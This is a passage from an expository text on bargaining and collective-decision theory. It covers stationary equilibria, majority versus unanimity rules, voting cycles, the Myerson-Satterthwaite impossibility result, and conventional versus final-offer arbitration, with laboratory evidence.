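One remedy is to assume stationary strategies: each party behaves the same way whenever it faces the same situation, whatever happened before, so nobody can punish a past proposal. In Shaked's game, the shares of the first, second and third proposers are then proportional to 1, δ and δ², so they would divide the 90 into about 33.2, 29.9 and 26.9. The shares become equal as δ approaches 1. Kultti and Vartiainen (2008) prove in *Bargaining with many players* that the stationary outcome is also unique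 when the first party to refuse proposes next, even if the parties have different attitudes to delay.

Binmore and colleagues doubt that assuming stationary strategies is justified, at least for two parties. If a party is supposed to offer an even split but has always demanded 60%, stationarity requires the other side to keep expecting an even split. A possible defence is that parties find complicated strategies burdensome. Chatterjee and Sabourian showed in 2000 that parties who dislike complexity end up with stationary strategies anyway.

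Another remedy is to let a party that is satisfied with its share take it and leave while the others bargain over the rest, as in the game Krishna and Serrano analysed in *Multilateral Bargaining* (1996). Suppose B again proposes 30 each, and A accepts and leaves. If C refuses, only 60 remains for B and C to divide, and Rubinstein's argument applies. Even as the next proposer, C would get about 31.6, worth 28.4 today, so C should take the 30. C can no longer threaten to hold out for all 90, and the game has a single equilibrium.

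The outcome depends on how parties leave the negotiation and on whom a refusal harms. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, found that several outcomes become possible again if each party learns only its own share. Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, had the parties meet two at a time, with one leaving after each session, and found a unique outcome that approaches the Nash solution. Their *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Protocol* (2003) let each pair bargain over who leaves, and multiple outcomes returned, some of them wasteful. Driesen (2021), in *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat*, showed that if a rejected offer harms only the party that made it, each party's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

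### A bystander who changes the split

Even stationary strategies do not always lead to the Nash solution. In *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space*, Kultti and Vartiainen (2009) prove that stationary equilibria converge to it as the time between offers shrinks, provided the Pareto frontier is smooth. Their counterexample without smoothness is a problem that also caused trouble for Raiffa's steps, in which the first two parties share a total of 1 and the third can have up to 1 without taking anything from them. The Nash solution is (1/2, 1/2, 1), but a stationary equilibrium tends to (1/3, 2/3, 1).

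The parties take turns proposing in the order 1, 2, 3. If the second party refuses an offer from the first, it makes its own offer in the next round. If the first refuses an offer from the second, it must wait while the third makes one. The first party therefore loses twice as much by waiting for its own turn, so it settles for half as much as the second. If the order were 1, 3, 2, the shares of the first and second parties would be reversed.

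The frontier in this example has a sharp edge and flat walls, and the walls allow other stationary equilibria. Kultti and Vartiainen note that a slightly altered problem without flat walls has only one stationary equilibrium, close to (1/3, 2/3, 1).

### Optimism about the next turn

So far, the parties have agreed about who will get to propose. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) studies what happens when each party overrates its own chances of proposing. The proposer is drawn at random in each round, and a proposal again needs everyone's consent. In one example, there are three parties and five rounds, δ is 0.57, and each party is certain that it will be the proposer in every future round. The outcome can be found by working backwards from the last round.

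| Round | Value of waiting, to each party | Left for the proposer after paying the other two | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 57% | Nothing, since the other two want 114% | No |
| 3 | 32.5% | 35.0% | Yes |
| 2 | 20.0% | 60.1% | Yes |
| 1 | 34.2% | 31.5% | No |

The proposer in round 2 does so well that nobody will accept a small share in round 1. The parties therefore wait, which destroys 43% of the surplus. All three know that some immediate agreement would be better for everyone, but they disagree about which one.

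Optimism can delay agreement in arbitrarily long talks only when δy exceeds 1, where y is the sum of the parties' estimates of their own chances of proposing, minus 1. Two parties can never reach this threshold, because their estimates add up to at most 2. Under majority rule the threshold rises to 2, which three parties cannot reach either. Majority rule makes optimists more willing to settle, because those who hold out risk being excluded from the deal. In all these cases the losses from delay become small if offers follow one another quickly, so persistent optimism explains large losses only where each round takes a long time.

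### What a bare majority costs

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of majority bargaining in 1989. A randomly chosen member proposes a division of the surplus. If the proposal fails, the surplus shrinks to a fraction δ of its size and a new proposer is drawn. With stationary strategies and identical members, each of n members expects 1/n of the next round's surplus, so it will accept δ/n of the current surplus today. The proposer offers that share only to as many other members as it needs for a majority.

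Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, work out the case of three members with δ at 0.9. If they are dividing 90, a member must be offered at least 27 to vote yes. Under unanimity, the proposer gives 27 to each of the others and keeps 36. Under majority rule, the proposer gives 27 to one of them, keeps 63, and leaves the third with nothing. A proposal of 30 each would pass under either rule, but a selfish proposer has no reason to make it.

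In a larger body with majority rule, the proposer keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

of the surplus. With 101 very patient members, that is just over half. Fifty others get about 1% each, and the remaining fifty get nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer too would get only about 1%. This prediction again relies on stationary strategies. According to a summary of the original paper, *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), members who react to past proposals can sustain any division if there are at least five of them and δ exceeds (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.875 for five members.

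Majority rule can also make a group settle too soon. Suppose three members can divide 70 today or 100 tomorrow, waiting has no other drawback, and tomorrow's randomly chosen proposer will take everything. Each member expects 33.3 on average from waiting. Today's proposer can win the one vote needed by offering 33.3 and keep 36.7, so the group gives up 30 by agreeing now. Under unanimity the proposer would have to offer 33.3 to both other members and would keep only 3.3, so the group waits. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* attributes this result about majority rule to a 2002 paper by Eraslan and Merlo.

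Majority rule also does not guarantee a quick deal when members have committed themselves to large demands. Eraslan, Evdokimov and Niu (2023) model three players whose demands are so large that no two are compatible. For instance, if each insists on 60%, any two together demand 120%. Each player then waits for another to give way.

### The median on a line

When members choose a budget instead of dividing money, a proposer has less freedom to buy votes, and the outcome depends on the members' preferred budgets. In a 1948 paper, Duncan Black showed that if an odd number of voters each prefer budgets closer to their own ideal, the median ideal beats every alternative. Any higher budget loses because the median voter and everyone with a lower ideal prefer the median, and any lower budget loses in the same way.

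With ideals of 0, 30 and 90, the midpoint between the extremes, 45, and the average, 40, therefore lose to 30. Pretending to want 140 would help the party at 90 if the group took an average, but it doesn't help in a vote. The group can also reach the median in steps. Any proposal between 15 and 45 would beat 45, and each later winner must be closer to 30 than the last.

The result fails if some voters dislike the middle. For example, when the three towns that could not agree on a hospital site vote on two sites at a time, East beats North by two votes to one, South beats East, and North beats South. A vote breaks their deadlock, but the winner depends on which two sites they compare last.

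### No stable point in a plane

With two issues, the median result usually fails, even when everybody prefers proposals closer to their ideal. In this example, the three parties' ideal combinations of budget and completion date form an equilateral triangle ABC with sides of length 2. The centre is the obvious compromise because it is equally far from all three ideals. The table compares it with the midpoint of side AB and with a point on side AC that is 0.8 from A.

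| Proposal | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.155 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| Midpoint of AB | 1 | 1 | 1.732 |
| Point on AC | 0.8 | 1.744 | 1.2 |

The midpoint of AB beats the centre with the votes of A and B, because it is 0.155 closer to each of their ideals, though it is 0.577 further from C's. C can then propose the point on AC, which both A and C prefer to the midpoint. But B and C prefer the centre to that point, so a third vote returns the group to the centre. By symmetry, the midpoints of the other two sides also beat the centre.

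Every other proposal can be beaten too. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving a proposal directly towards the line through two voters' ideals brings it closer to both ideals. Since no point lies on all three such lines, two voters can always improve on the current proposal. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters prefer proposals closer to their ideals and no point is unbeatable, a suitable series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, including points far outside the triangle. This gives whoever sets the agenda great power over the outcome.

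Under unanimity, the centre would stay in place once adopted, because any move away from it takes at least one party further from its ideal. The same is true of every other point in the triangle, so unanimity would protect a lopsided first agreement as well as a fair one.

### Unanimity and majority in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg compared majority and unanimity rule with groups of three Oxford students dividing £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. In theory, the first proposal should pass under both rules, but unanimity led to more delay, partly because it required an extra vote and partly because individuals were more likely to reject offers. They may have rejected more offers because a tough negotiator has to be paid off under unanimity but is easy to leave out of a majority. Unanimity also produced more equal divisions, and everyone received something.

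Their second experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), used 101 subjects in groups of three or seven. The surplus now halved after each round without agreement. Every subject made a proposal and voted on all the others, and the computer then picked which proposal would count. The table gives the share of first-round proposals that won enough votes and how much of the surplus a selfish proposer should have kept.

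| Rule and group size | Proposals that passed | Proposer's predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, three members | 88% | 83% |
| Majority, seven members | 75% | 76% |
| Unanimity, three members | 74% | 66% |
| Unanimity, seven members | 67% | 52% |

Proposals failed more often in larger groups and under unanimity. The evidence is stronger for group size, because the effect of unanimity was significant only at the 10% level after allowing for similarities between subjects in the same session. Miller and Vanberg had expected unanimity to raise the failure rate more in larger groups, but it raised the rate by 14 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of seven. They attribute the failures to the number of votes required, to people who refused less than an equal share, and to proposers in large groups who demanded more relative to that share.

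In other experiments with the same game, proposers also took much less than the theory predicts. Many left some members out but divided the money more evenly among the rest. Subjects therefore seem to favor equal shares here, as they did in two-party experiments, though often only within the winning coalition. Proposers took more when subjects could talk before voting.

In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, each second of discussion before a proposal raised the chance that the game would end without one. Groups talked longer when a proposal needed unanimous approval.

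Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found longer delays but more equal divisions when members could propose amendments before the final vote. Baron and Ferejohn (1989) had also analysed this case, but Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, conclude that that analysis was incomplete. In the equilibria they study, delays tend to be longer and shares less equal than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

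### Averages and procedures in the European Union

The Council of the European Union decides some questions unanimously and others by qualified majority, so its laws offer a test outside the laboratory. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and their colleagues asked experts about 162 disputed issues in 66 legislative proposals. For each issue, the experts placed the positions of the member states, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and rated how much each cared about it.

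The researchers then compared several models by their average error, the distance between the predicted and the actual outcome. The compromise model predicts the average of all positions, weighted by each party's power and its interest in the issue. If three equally powerful parties want 0, 30 and 90, and the last cares twice as much as the others, the prediction is 52.5. Procedural models base their predictions on the formal rules about who can propose and whose vote is decisive. If the decisive party is the one at 30, and a procedural model therefore predicts 30, an actual outcome of 50 gives it an error of 20, compared with 2.5 for the compromise model. Across all the issues, models of compromise and informal bargaining had smaller average errors than procedural ones.

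This is evidence that outcomes tend to lie between the parties' positions, but weaker evidence that formal rules matter little. Mistakes in the data can distort a procedural prediction more than an average. If an expert misplaces one of 15 equally weighted governments by 30 points, the average moves by 2, whereas a procedural prediction can move by the full 30 if that government is decisive. An average could therefore predict more accurately even if the voting rules had determined every outcome.

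## Midpoint prices when reservation values are private

Models of voting usually assume that the parties know one another's preferences, but a seller rarely knows how much a buyer would pay, and the buyer rarely knows the lowest price the seller would accept. When they haggle, each learns a little from the other's offers, but the simplest formal rule for splitting the difference leaves haggling out. The buyer and the seller each write down one price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale, and neither can make another offer.

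Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this rule in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A lower bid gets the buyer a better price if there is a deal, but makes a deal less likely. The seller faces the same trade-off when asking a higher price.

### How far to shade a bid

Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller asked exactly c, a buyer with a value of 0.9 who bid 0.9 would trade 90% of the time at an average price of 0.675, for an expected gain of about 0.20. A bid of 0.6 would succeed only 60% of the time, but at an average price of 0.45, which raises the expected gain to 0.27. Honest bidding on both sides is therefore not an equilibrium.

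To find one, suppose that asks are spread evenly upwards from a lowest ask L. A buyer who bids b then trades with a probability proportional to b − L and pays (3b + L)/4 on average, so the best bid maximises

(b − L) × (v − (3b + L)/4)

This gives b = (2v + L)/3. By the same reasoning, if H is the highest bid that any buyer makes, the seller's best ask is (2c + H)/3. The lowest ask comes from a seller with a cost of 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so H = (2 + L)/3. Together these give L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the strategies are

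buyer's bid = ⅔v + 1/12

seller's ask = ⅔c + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. With a value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, the buyer bids 0.683, the seller asks 0.45, and they trade at about 0.567. With a value of 0.7 and a cost of 0.5, the buyer bids 0.55 and the seller asks 0.583, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a gain of 0.2.

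If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases with no trade as zero. In this equilibrium it is 9/64, or about 84% of that. Only about 16% of the potential gain is lost, even though 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, because the trades that fail are the ones with the least to gain.

### Why no rule avoids the loss

A better rule might seem able to rescue the missed deals, perhaps with more rounds or a different price formula. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can rescue them all. Their theorem assumes the following about the parties:

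- One seller has a single indivisible object, and one buyer wants it.
- Each knows its own value for the object but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade would be worthwhile.
- Both are neutral towards risk, and an extra unit of money is worth the same to them whatever the outcome.

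The rule must also meet three conditions. Each party's strategy must be its best reply to the other's. Each party, knowing its own value, must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away. No outsider may put in money. Under these premises, no bargaining procedure leads to a trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The proof does not depend on the details of the bargaining procedure. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could ask both parties for their values and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, its original strategy would not have been a best reply. So it is enough to study rules under which both parties report honestly.

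Suppose such a rule produced every worthwhile trade in the example with values between 0 and 1. A buyer who values the object at 0.80 could report 0.79 and get the same terms as a buyer whose value is 0.79, but would value the object 0.01 more. To make honest reporting worthwhile, the rule must give the 0.80 buyer a larger expected gain than the 0.79 buyer, by about 0.01 times the 79% chance of a trade. Adding up these increments from 0 to v gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. Sellers need another 1/6 for the same reason. The two parties must therefore receive at least 1/3 between them on average, but the trades produce only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply at least another 1/6.

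Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades cannot take place. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example the value must exceed the cost by at least 1/2 on average across the trades that take place, whereas the average would be 1/3 if every worthwhile trade did. Excluding the trades with the smallest gains raises the average while losing as little total gain as possible, and the average reaches 1/2 once every trade with a gain below 1/4 is excluded. The linear equilibrium of the midpoint rule excludes exactly these trades, so no equilibrium of any other bargaining game can produce a larger expected gain in this example. A broker who controlled the sale and maximized profit would allow only trades with a gain of at least 1/2, and half of the possible gains would be lost.

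The theorem depends on its assumptions about the possible values and about money. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces the only worthwhile trade, between a cost of 1 and a value of 3, and each party only has to say whether they accept. Even a small chance of values in between makes the theorem apply again. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that full efficiency can also be possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

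For decades nobody knew how large the unavoidable loss could be. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best rule for any given pair of distributions captures at least half of the possible gains, and for some pairs barely more. In *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) showed that the guarantee rises to about 72% when the buyer's distribution has no heavy upper tail (technically, a monotone hazard rate). If each side has only two possible values, the guarantee is 8/9. The same guarantees hold in markets with many buyers and sellers. But the best rule depends on the distributions, so these figures do not apply to the midpoint rule.

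### Other equilibria of the midpoint rule

The midpoint rule has many equilibria besides the linear one, and some are far worse. If the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, neither can gain by changing alone, and they never trade. In another equilibrium, trade happens only at a price of 0.5. The buyer bids 0.5 if the object is worth at least that and 0 otherwise, while the seller asks 0.5 if the cost is no higher and 1 otherwise. This equilibrium captures 75% of the possible gains. A buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 trade here but not in the linear equilibrium. If the value is 0.9 and the cost is 0.55, they trade only in the linear equilibrium.

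*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, one with smooth strategies and one in which bids move in steps. Their efficiency ranges from the best any rule could achieve down to zero. The paper calls this discouraging for anyone who wants to use the rule, unless real bargainers settle on linear strategies.

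### Bids in the laboratory

Radner and Schotter tested this in eight experiments, reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989). Their subjects captured a large part of the possible gains, and their bids broadly resembled the linear equilibrium.

Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, examined whether people would stop shading their bids if doing so no longer raised their earnings. The seller's cost lay between 0 and 100 and the buyer's value between 0 and 200. Forty undergraduates bid in 50 rounds, with a new, randomly chosen partner each time. Whenever a pair made a deal, the experimenters paid each side a bonus of half the difference between the bid and the ask. With the bonus, a buyer earns the value minus the seller's ask, and a seller earns the buyer's bid minus the cost. A party's own bid then affects only whether there is a deal, so an honest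 bid is best whatever the other side does. The instructions gave these two formulas without mentioning a bonus. The table compares the results with those of an earlier experiment that had no bonus.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' bids more than 5 below value | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Sellers' asks more than 5 above cost | 81.2% | 40.5% |
| Buyers' bids equal to value | 9.7% | 30.9% |
| Sellers' asks equal to cost | 2.5% | 22.2% |
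| Rounds with a deal | 54.4% | 67.7% |
| Possible gains from trade captured | 86.2% | 94.4% |

Without the bonus, subjects came close to the theory, since the linear equilibrium for these ranges would capture about 89% of the gains on average. With the bonus, many kept shading at their own expense. The figure for sellers is the clearer evidence of this, because a buyer with a value above 100 could safely bid as little as 100, as no honest seller would ask for more. Sellers' asks moved closer to their costs in the second half of the session, so some of the shading may have been a habit subjects were slowly losing.

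Paying for honesty also tempts buyers and sellers to collude. If the buyer bids 200 and the seller asks 0, they raise each other's earnings at the experimenters' expense. Three of the twenty sellers regularly asked for less than their cost, apparently to invite such collusion.

### A project that needs everyone's consent

Private information is a greater obstacle to agreement when many parties must approve one project. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires unanimous consent. They proved that, under mild conditions and with independent private values, the chance that the group approves an efficient project falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the project is efficient.

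Suppose a group of towns is considering a flood barrier that costs 50 per town. Each town values the barrier at either 100 or 20, with equal probability, and only the town itself knows which. The barrier is worth building if at least 37.5% of the towns value it at 100. If the towns split the cost equally, a single town that values it at 20 will refuse to pay its 50 and block the project.

A better rule would charge keen towns more, but a keen town can claim that its value is only 20. In a large group, one false claim hardly affects whether the barrier is built. To keep keen towns honest, the rule must let each keep at least what it would gain by lying, which is 80 whenever the group would still have built the barrier. A keen town adds 100 to what the group can collect. A town with a value of 20 in effect subtracts 60, because it pays at most 20 and offering it that low price means leaving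 80 with a keen town. To cover the cost of 50 per town, an average of at least 68.75% of the towns must be keen in the cases where the group builds. As the group grows, the share of keen towns settles near one half, so the group can build only very rarely.

| Number of towns | Chance that the barrier is worth building | Highest possible chance of agreement | Chance of agreement with equal cost shares |
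|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 25% |
| 10 | 83% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.02% | Practically zero |

Adding participants has the opposite effect in an ordinary market. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) found in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that more traders can bring the outcome closer to full efficiency. A buyer in such a market who bids too far below their true value may lose the object to a rival, but no other town can take the place of one that refuses to consent to the barrier.

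### What weakens the result

The difficulty disappears if the least enthusiastic party would accept an equal share of the cost. If each town paid 15, every town would gain from the barrier, and none would need to report its value. Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, identify a similar exception for projects that a few randomly chosen members pay for. Large groups can carry out such a project if everyone knows that all members would accept the lottery before the draw.

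The result also depends on how fast the cost grows. Mailath and Postlewaite assume that it rises in proportion to the number of parties. In *Strength in Numbers*, Xi and Xie (2021) find that the most a group can collect grows with the square root of that number when some members may place almost no value on the project. A group that becomes a hundred times larger can raise only about ten times as much money. If the cost grows more slowly than the square root, the chance of agreement can approach 1, and if it grows faster, the chance falls to zero. A large group could pay for a lighthouse with a fixed cost, but not for a service whose cost rises with every member. The result also depends on the parties' values being independent. Xi and Xie report that Kosenok and Severinov showed in 2008 that full efficiency is possible if the values are correlated and the designer of the rule knows exactly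 how.

Another solution is to make consent binding before anyone knows who will have to contribute. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) gives the example of a community event that needs three volunteers out of ten members and is worth 0.5 to each member. Each member who volunteers gives up something worth up to 1. If a lottery picks the volunteers, even a member who would give up 1 expects to lose only 0.3 on average, so all ten would agree to the lottery. But a member who would give up 0.8 and is then picked would rather let the event fail than turn up.

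If members can back out in this way, large groups succeed only when the number of volunteers they need grows more slowly than the group size to the power of 2/3. For example, if a group becomes eight times as large, the number of volunteers it needs must grow less than fourfold. Beyond that limit, very large groups fail even when organised, but organisation helps smaller ones considerably. An organiser can ask who is willing, choose the volunteers from those who say yes, and call the event off if there are too few. The chance of success then falls slowly as the group grows, whereas in an unorganised group it drops to exactly zero at some finite size. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that this simple scheme can still work for groups with thousands of members.

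## Arbitrators who split the difference

When parties cannot agree because one holds a veto or because nobody knows the others' limits, they can let an arbitrator impose terms. This guarantees a settlement but changes what the parties gain by conceding beforehand.

Suppose a union demands a raise of 8%, the employer offers 4%, and both know that the arbitrator will award the midpoint, 6%. If the union demands 10% instead, it gets 7%. Each point it adds to its demand raises the award by half a point, and each point it concedes lowers the award by the same amount. An extreme demand might end a voluntary negotiation without a deal, but the union doesn't run that risk here because the award binds the employer. The employer has the same reason to offer less. Both sides therefore stop conceding and leave the decision to the arbitrator. Economists call this the chilling effect, and it is the main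 objection to conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator may impose any terms.

Bloom (1988), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, points out that if arbitrators gave the final offers a fixed weight, those offers would always be extreme and every negotiation would end in arbitration. In practice, fewer than a third of negotiations end in arbitration, and the final offers are typically no more than a few percentage points apart.

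### Do arbitrators choose the midpoint?

Arbitrators have several reasons to compromise. Compromising makes them look fair to both sides, who may hire them again, and it takes less work than studying the case. They may also learn from the offers which settlements both sides could accept.

Records of real awards cannot easily show whether arbitrators split the difference, as Farber (1981) explained in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*. Suppose the facts of a case lead everyone to expect an award of 6%. The parties might then place their offers around that figure, with the union demanding 8% and the employer offering 4%. An award of 6% would look like a compromise because it is the midpoint, but the arbitrator would have chosen it even without seeing the offers.

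Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the offers themselves. For *Arbitrator Decision Making*, Bazerman and Farber asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 invented cases. The awards depended on both the offers and the facts, and the arbitrators gave the facts more weight when the offers were far apart.

Such a pattern would limit the reward for exaggeration. Suppose the facts point to 6%, the employer offers 4%, and the arbitrator's award is a weighted average of 6% and the midpoint of the offers. The weight on the midpoint is 0.8 when the offers are 4 points apart, 0.4 when they are 12 apart and 0.2 when they are 16 apart. A union that demands 8% gets 6%, and one that demands 16% gets 7.6%. If it demands 20%, it gets only 7.2%, because the arbitrator gives the midpoint less weight.

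Bloom objects that Bazerman and Farber varied the facts and the offers independently, so the facts sometimes pointed to an award far from both offers. The arbitrators chose one side's offer in 25% of their decisions and went outside the range of the offers in another 13%. Both outcomes are rare in real arbitration. The arbitrators may therefore have discounted some offers because they looked absurd, and not only because the two offers were far apart.

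Bloom's own experiment used four police pay disputes from New Jersey. Arbitrators read the background, both sides' arguments and the relevant statistics. Different arbitrators received the same case with different final offers, so the facts could not explain any difference between their awards. These are the results for one town, North Bergen:

| Employer's offer | Union's demand | Midpoint | Average award |
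|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 7% | 6.97% |
| 3.5% | 9% | 6.25% | 5.70% |
| 0% | 9% | 4.5% | 4.30% |

Over all four cases, raising the midpoint by 1 point raised the award by about 0.88 points, so one side could move the award by about 0.44 points in its favor by exaggerating its position by 1 point. Individual arbitrators were less mechanical than these averages suggest. Only eight of the 55 awards fell exactly at the midpoint, and almost all the arbitrators justified their decisions by the facts. Bloom thinks they did consider the facts, but weighed them so differently from one another that the effect looks random in the data.

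Unlike Bazerman and Farber, Bloom found no sign that arbitrators gave the facts more weight when the offers were further apart. Bloom's experiment used 55 unpaid volunteers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its offers also stayed close to ones that real parties had made and argued for. The two studies are compatible if arbitrators compromise between plausible offers and give less weight to implausible ones. A union could then gain by exaggerating, but only up to a point.

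### Forbidding the midpoint

In 1966 Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer and cannot compromise. The idea is that an extreme offer will probably lose, so each side has a reason to be moderate. Major League Baseball has used this method for salaries since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some disputes over medical bills since 2022.

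That reason is real, but it does not bring the offers together. Let a be the employer's offer, b the union's demand and m the midpoint between them. The arbitrator has a preferred award, which the parties do not know, and picks whichever offer is closer to it. If F(m) is the probability that the preferred award lies below m, the expected award is

a × F(m) + b × (1 − F(m))

Suppose the union raises its demand by a small unit. It gains that unit whenever the arbitrator picks its demand, which has probability 1 − F(m). But the midpoint also rises by half a unit, so the union wins less often. Its chance of winning falls by f(m)/2, where f is the probability density of the preferred award, and losing costs the union b − a. At the union's best demand, the gain and the loss are equal:

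1 − F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2

The same reasoning for the employer gives

F(m) = (b − a) × f(m)/2

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(m) must be one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median of the arbitrator's preferred award, and the gap between the offers is

b − a = 1/f(m)

If the preferred award is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, its density at the median is about 0.04 and the offers are about 25 apart, or 37.5 and 62.5 if the median is 50. The gap grows in proportion to the parties' uncertainty about the arbitrator's preference, and would vanish only if they knew that preference exactly. Final-offer arbitration thus limits exaggeration, which a pure midpoint rule does not.

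Stevens expected the risk of losing to make cautious parties settle. In this example, that risk is only slightly greater than under conventional arbitration with an arbitrator who ignores the offers. The standard deviation of the award rises from 10 to 12.5, but the rule also prevents awards below 37.5 or above 62.5, which would make up about 21% of conventional awards.

Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill proposed combined arbitration in 1986 to close the gap between the two sides' offers. If the arbitrator's preferred award lies between the offers, the closer offer becomes the award, as in final-offer arbitration. If it lies outside them, the arbitrator imposes the preferred award.

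Under this rule, when the arbitrator's preferred award is above 62.5, the union receives that award whatever it demanded. A higher demand helps the union only when the preferred award is between 50 and 62.5, which happens 39% of the time, compared with 50% under the final-offer rule. The loss from moving the midpoint is the same as before, so the union gains by lowering its demand. The employer likewise gains by raising its offer, and the same holds at every smaller gap until the two meet at 50.

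### Dispute rates in experiments

*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990) compared arbitration rules while keeping uncertainty about the arbitrator constant. A computer drew the "fair" awards from the same distribution under each rule. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitration and bargainers lost the whole sum if they failed to agree. They were also rarer when conventional awards were less predictable, which suggests that some bargainers disliked risk.

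Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, added the combined rule. Each of 48 pairs of students bargained over $2 in 20 two-minute rounds, five under each arbitration rule and five with no arbitration. They negotiated over a number. A higher number gave one player more money and the other less, and 500 split the money equally. A computer drew the arbitrator's preferred number from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60, and the players saw 100 earlier draws. The theory predicts final offers of 425 and 575 under the final-offer rule and 500 from both sides under the combined rule.

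Of the three forms of arbitration, combined arbitration led to the most disputes and conventional arbitration to the fewest. The difference between these two was statistically significant, but the difference between conventional and final-offer arbitration was significant in only some of the analyses. The parties' final offers were no closer together under combined arbitration than under final-offer arbitration.

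Dickinson attributes this to optimism. In related experiments, players who wanted a low number expected the arbitrator's preferred number to average 466, and those who wanted a high number expected 524, each side erring in its own favour. If the offers stand at 425 and 575, an optimist on the high side expects an outcome of about 524 under the conventional rule, 523 under the final-offer rule and 529 under the combined rule. The combined rule looks best to this player because it awards the player's own offer when the arbitrator's judgment is moderately favourable, and the arbitrator's number when the judgment is more favourable than that offer.

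These figures fit the high dispute rate under combined arbitration, but they do not explain why the final-offer rule should do worse than the conventional one. For that, the offers would have to be further apart than in the calculation, and the average gap in these experiments was the same, about 2.5 standard deviations.

A later experiment, *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, measured optimism and attitudes to risk separately. The average participant was both optimistic and averse to risk. Optimists were more likely to end up in a dispute, but risk aversion had no significant effect on dispute rates. If this holds more widely, Stevens's plan to frighten the parties into agreement could backfire, because greater uncertainty leaves more room for optimism. Dickinson (2014) reviews the field in *Alternative dispute resolution* and recommends putting a non-binding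 stage before arbitration instead.

### When final offers did better

Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, got a very different result with human arbitrators. Pairs of students took turns proposing how to divide 259 units of experimental money, with 50 pairs under each rule. From the third round on, each round cost 10 units. If the talks failed under either form of arbitration, a graduate student read the record of offers and decided. Disputes occurred in 8% of negotiations without arbitration, 34% with conventional arbitration and 14% with final-offer arbitration.

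The conventional arbitrators tended to split the difference. In 12 of the 17 disputes they decided, one bargainer had opened with a high demand and the other with a moderate one. The more demanding bargainer got more than half in 11 of these, with an average award of 151 units. Under the final-offer rule, the arbitrators chose the more equal offer in all seven disputes. Bargainers seem to have anticipated this, because 78% of all negotiations under that rule ended in a voluntary equal split, compared with 54% under conventional arbitration and 38% without arbitration.

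Kritikos attributes the difference from earlier experiments to the computerised arbitrators. A computer that draws awards at random ignores the offers, so the parties have no incentive to exaggerate that forbidding compromise could remove. Experiments with such arbitrators can test how parties respond to an uncertain award, but not whether final-offer arbitration cures the chilling effect.

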